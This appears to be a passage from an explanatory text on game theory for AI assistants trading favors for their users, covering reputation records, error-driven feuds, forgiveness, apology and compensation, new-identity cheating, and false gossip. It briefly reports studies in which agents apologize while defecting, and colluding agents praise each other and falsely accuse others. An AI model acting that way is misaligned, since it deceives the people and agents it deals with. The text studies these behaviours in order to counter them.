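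The table gives the lowest price Ana's assistant should accept if Carl pays in advance. The conditional weight is two thirds on someone who has treated her well and zero on someone who hasn't.

| What the log shows | Fixed weight of 1/3 | Fixed weight of 2/3 | Conditional weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl's side kept its deals | Free | Free | Free |
| Carl chose to back out | Free | Free | 1.00 |
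| Carl's software made a mistake | Free | Free | Free |
| A deal failed for unknown reasons, and the software fails 1 time in 20 | Free | Free | 0.55 |
| A deal failed for unknown reasons, and the software fails 1 time in 5 | Free | Free | Free |

For the last two rows, suppose Ana's assistant began 80% sure that Carl never backs out deliberately, and assumed that if he ever does, he does so half the time. After the failure, its confidence that he never does should fall to 28% if his software is reliable and 57% if it isn't. Multiplying these by two thirds gives average weights of 0.18 and 0.38.

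Unreliable software therefore gives Carl an excuse, and if he wanted to back out now and then, he might prefer to keep it. But the excuse should no longer count once Ana's assistant has told him about the double bookings, because failing to fix them is then his own conduct.

Carl's assistant also keeps a record of Ana, which includes her assistant's mistakes. *BazaarBench* (2026) tests this kind of risk in a simulated marketplace where agents trade for their users and publicly rate one another. An agent's failures there can affect its user's money, privacy and reputation. The benchmark covers ordinary instructions, deadline pressure and adversarial instructions, such as a user telling an agent to exploit other traders.

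### How small errors end cooperation

Now suppose the two assistants exchange favors in every round and both play tit-for-tat, but each makes the wrong move with a small probability *ε*. If *p* is the chance that each cooperates in this round, the chance in the next round is

$$p' = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

An assistant cooperates if it saw cooperation and makes no mistake, or if it saw a refusal and makes a mistake. If *ε* is the chance of a mistake, the gap between the cooperation rate and 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*ε* each round. Cooperation therefore always approaches 50%, but more slowly when errors are rarer. With one error in 100 moves, it falls from 100% to 75% after 34 rounds and 57% after 100.

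If Ana's assistant refuses once by mistake, Carl's refuses in the next round and Ana's in the one after. They keep taking turns refusing until another error, which is as likely to lead to mutual refusal as to mutual help. In the long run, all four outcomes are equally common, so each side earns on average (2 + 3 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1 per round instead of 2.

Forgiveness repairs most of the damage. If each assistant intends to help anyway after a fraction *g* of refusals, long-run cooperation becomes

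$$p = \frac{\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)g}{1 - (1-2\varepsilon)(1-g)}$$

With an error rate of 1 in 100, forgiving one refusal in three raises cooperation from 50% to 97%, and forgiving one in ten raises it to about 92%. Too much forgiveness removes a selfish partner's reason to help. Suppose there are no errors and Ana forgives a refusal with probability *g*. Helping lowers Carl's payoff by 1 now and raises the chance that Ana helps next time from *g* to 1, which adds 3(1 − *g*) to his expected payoff if there is a next time. With a continuation probability of two thirds, Carl does better by refusing if *g* is above one half.

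Human players also forgive about one refusal in three, but pairs of them often fail to return to helping each other, because the player who first refused is hardly more likely to help next than the player who was refused. Two forgiving tit-for-tat agents recover more often because the one that first refused immediately goes back to helping.

Prompting agents to be forgiving has less predictable results. Jung and colleagues told two agents in a group of five to treat occasional defections as mistakes and retaliate only briefly. Cooperation among the other three rose by 9 percentage points when the group ran on reasoning models and fell by 10 points when it ran on instruction-tuned models.

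Software can also report its own errors. *From Apology to Action* (2026) sets the outcome of a previous round, then lets both agents decide whether to apologize and, in a second experiment, whether to offer compensation. Both then choose whether to cooperate, which can expose a model that gives repair as its reason but defects anyway. A cheat loses nothing by only apologizing. In Ana's game, a player gains 1 by refusing to help a partner who helps, so having to pay compensation of more than 1 makes deliberate refusal unprofitable, but making up the victim's loss takes 3.

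### Shedding a bad record and spoiling a good one

Both assistants' records are useful only if they stay attached to the right party. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines the economics of reputation in markets where AI agents lack a persistent identity. Suppose everyone helps newcomers, and an agent with a helpful partner gets 2 in a round if it helps back and 3 if it refuses. If the agent can then buy a new name for less than 1, it does better by cheating under a new name every round than by cooperating.

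One remedy is to make newcomers help once before anyone helps them. A cheat then gets −1 and then 3 under each name, an average of 1 per round, less than the 2 from steady cooperation. Honest newcomers take the same initial loss, though, and a learner that watched how a community treated them could mistake the precaution for giving little weight to strangers' welfare.

It also helps to keep separate records for Carl and his software. If he replaces his assistant, the old double bookings are weak evidence about the new program, so its reliability record can start afresh, but the deal he chose to break should stay on his own record.

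False gossip causes the opposite problem. Zhu and colleagues added two colluders that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. Most of the models still earned more than the colluders, because agents could check public messages against their own experience. Ana's assistant can't do that with someone it has never met. Suppose 20% of strangers have refused someone without an excuse, and a report on whether a stranger did so is right 90% of the time. One accusation raises the chance of guilt to 69%, and a second, independent one raises it to 95%. The thresholds worked out for Carl were 50% for withholding a favor and 75% for punishing, so one accusation is enough to withhold a favor but not to punish. If the accusers are working together, the second report adds no evidence, and an assistant that treated the two as independent would punish someone whose chance of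 guilt is still 69%.

### Generosity without conditions

An assistant that gives the other person's gains a fixed weight of two thirds avoids feuds and ignores slander. But Carl's assistant only has to refuse once to learn that Ana's assistant will keep helping anyway. If Carl's assistant never helps again, Ana gives up 20 over 20 rounds and Carl gains 60. Ana's assistant would count this as a success, because its model gives her a net gain of 60 × 2/3 − 20 = 20.

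If Ana really values Carl's gains that much no matter what he does, she has given up nothing she would rather have kept. If the weight came from rounds with Ben, the model is wrong, and as with an old grudge, the assistant will never be able to correct it from its own log. A limit on unreturned favors would catch the mistake with little trouble. After three or four, the assistant could show Ana the record and ask whether she wants to continue.
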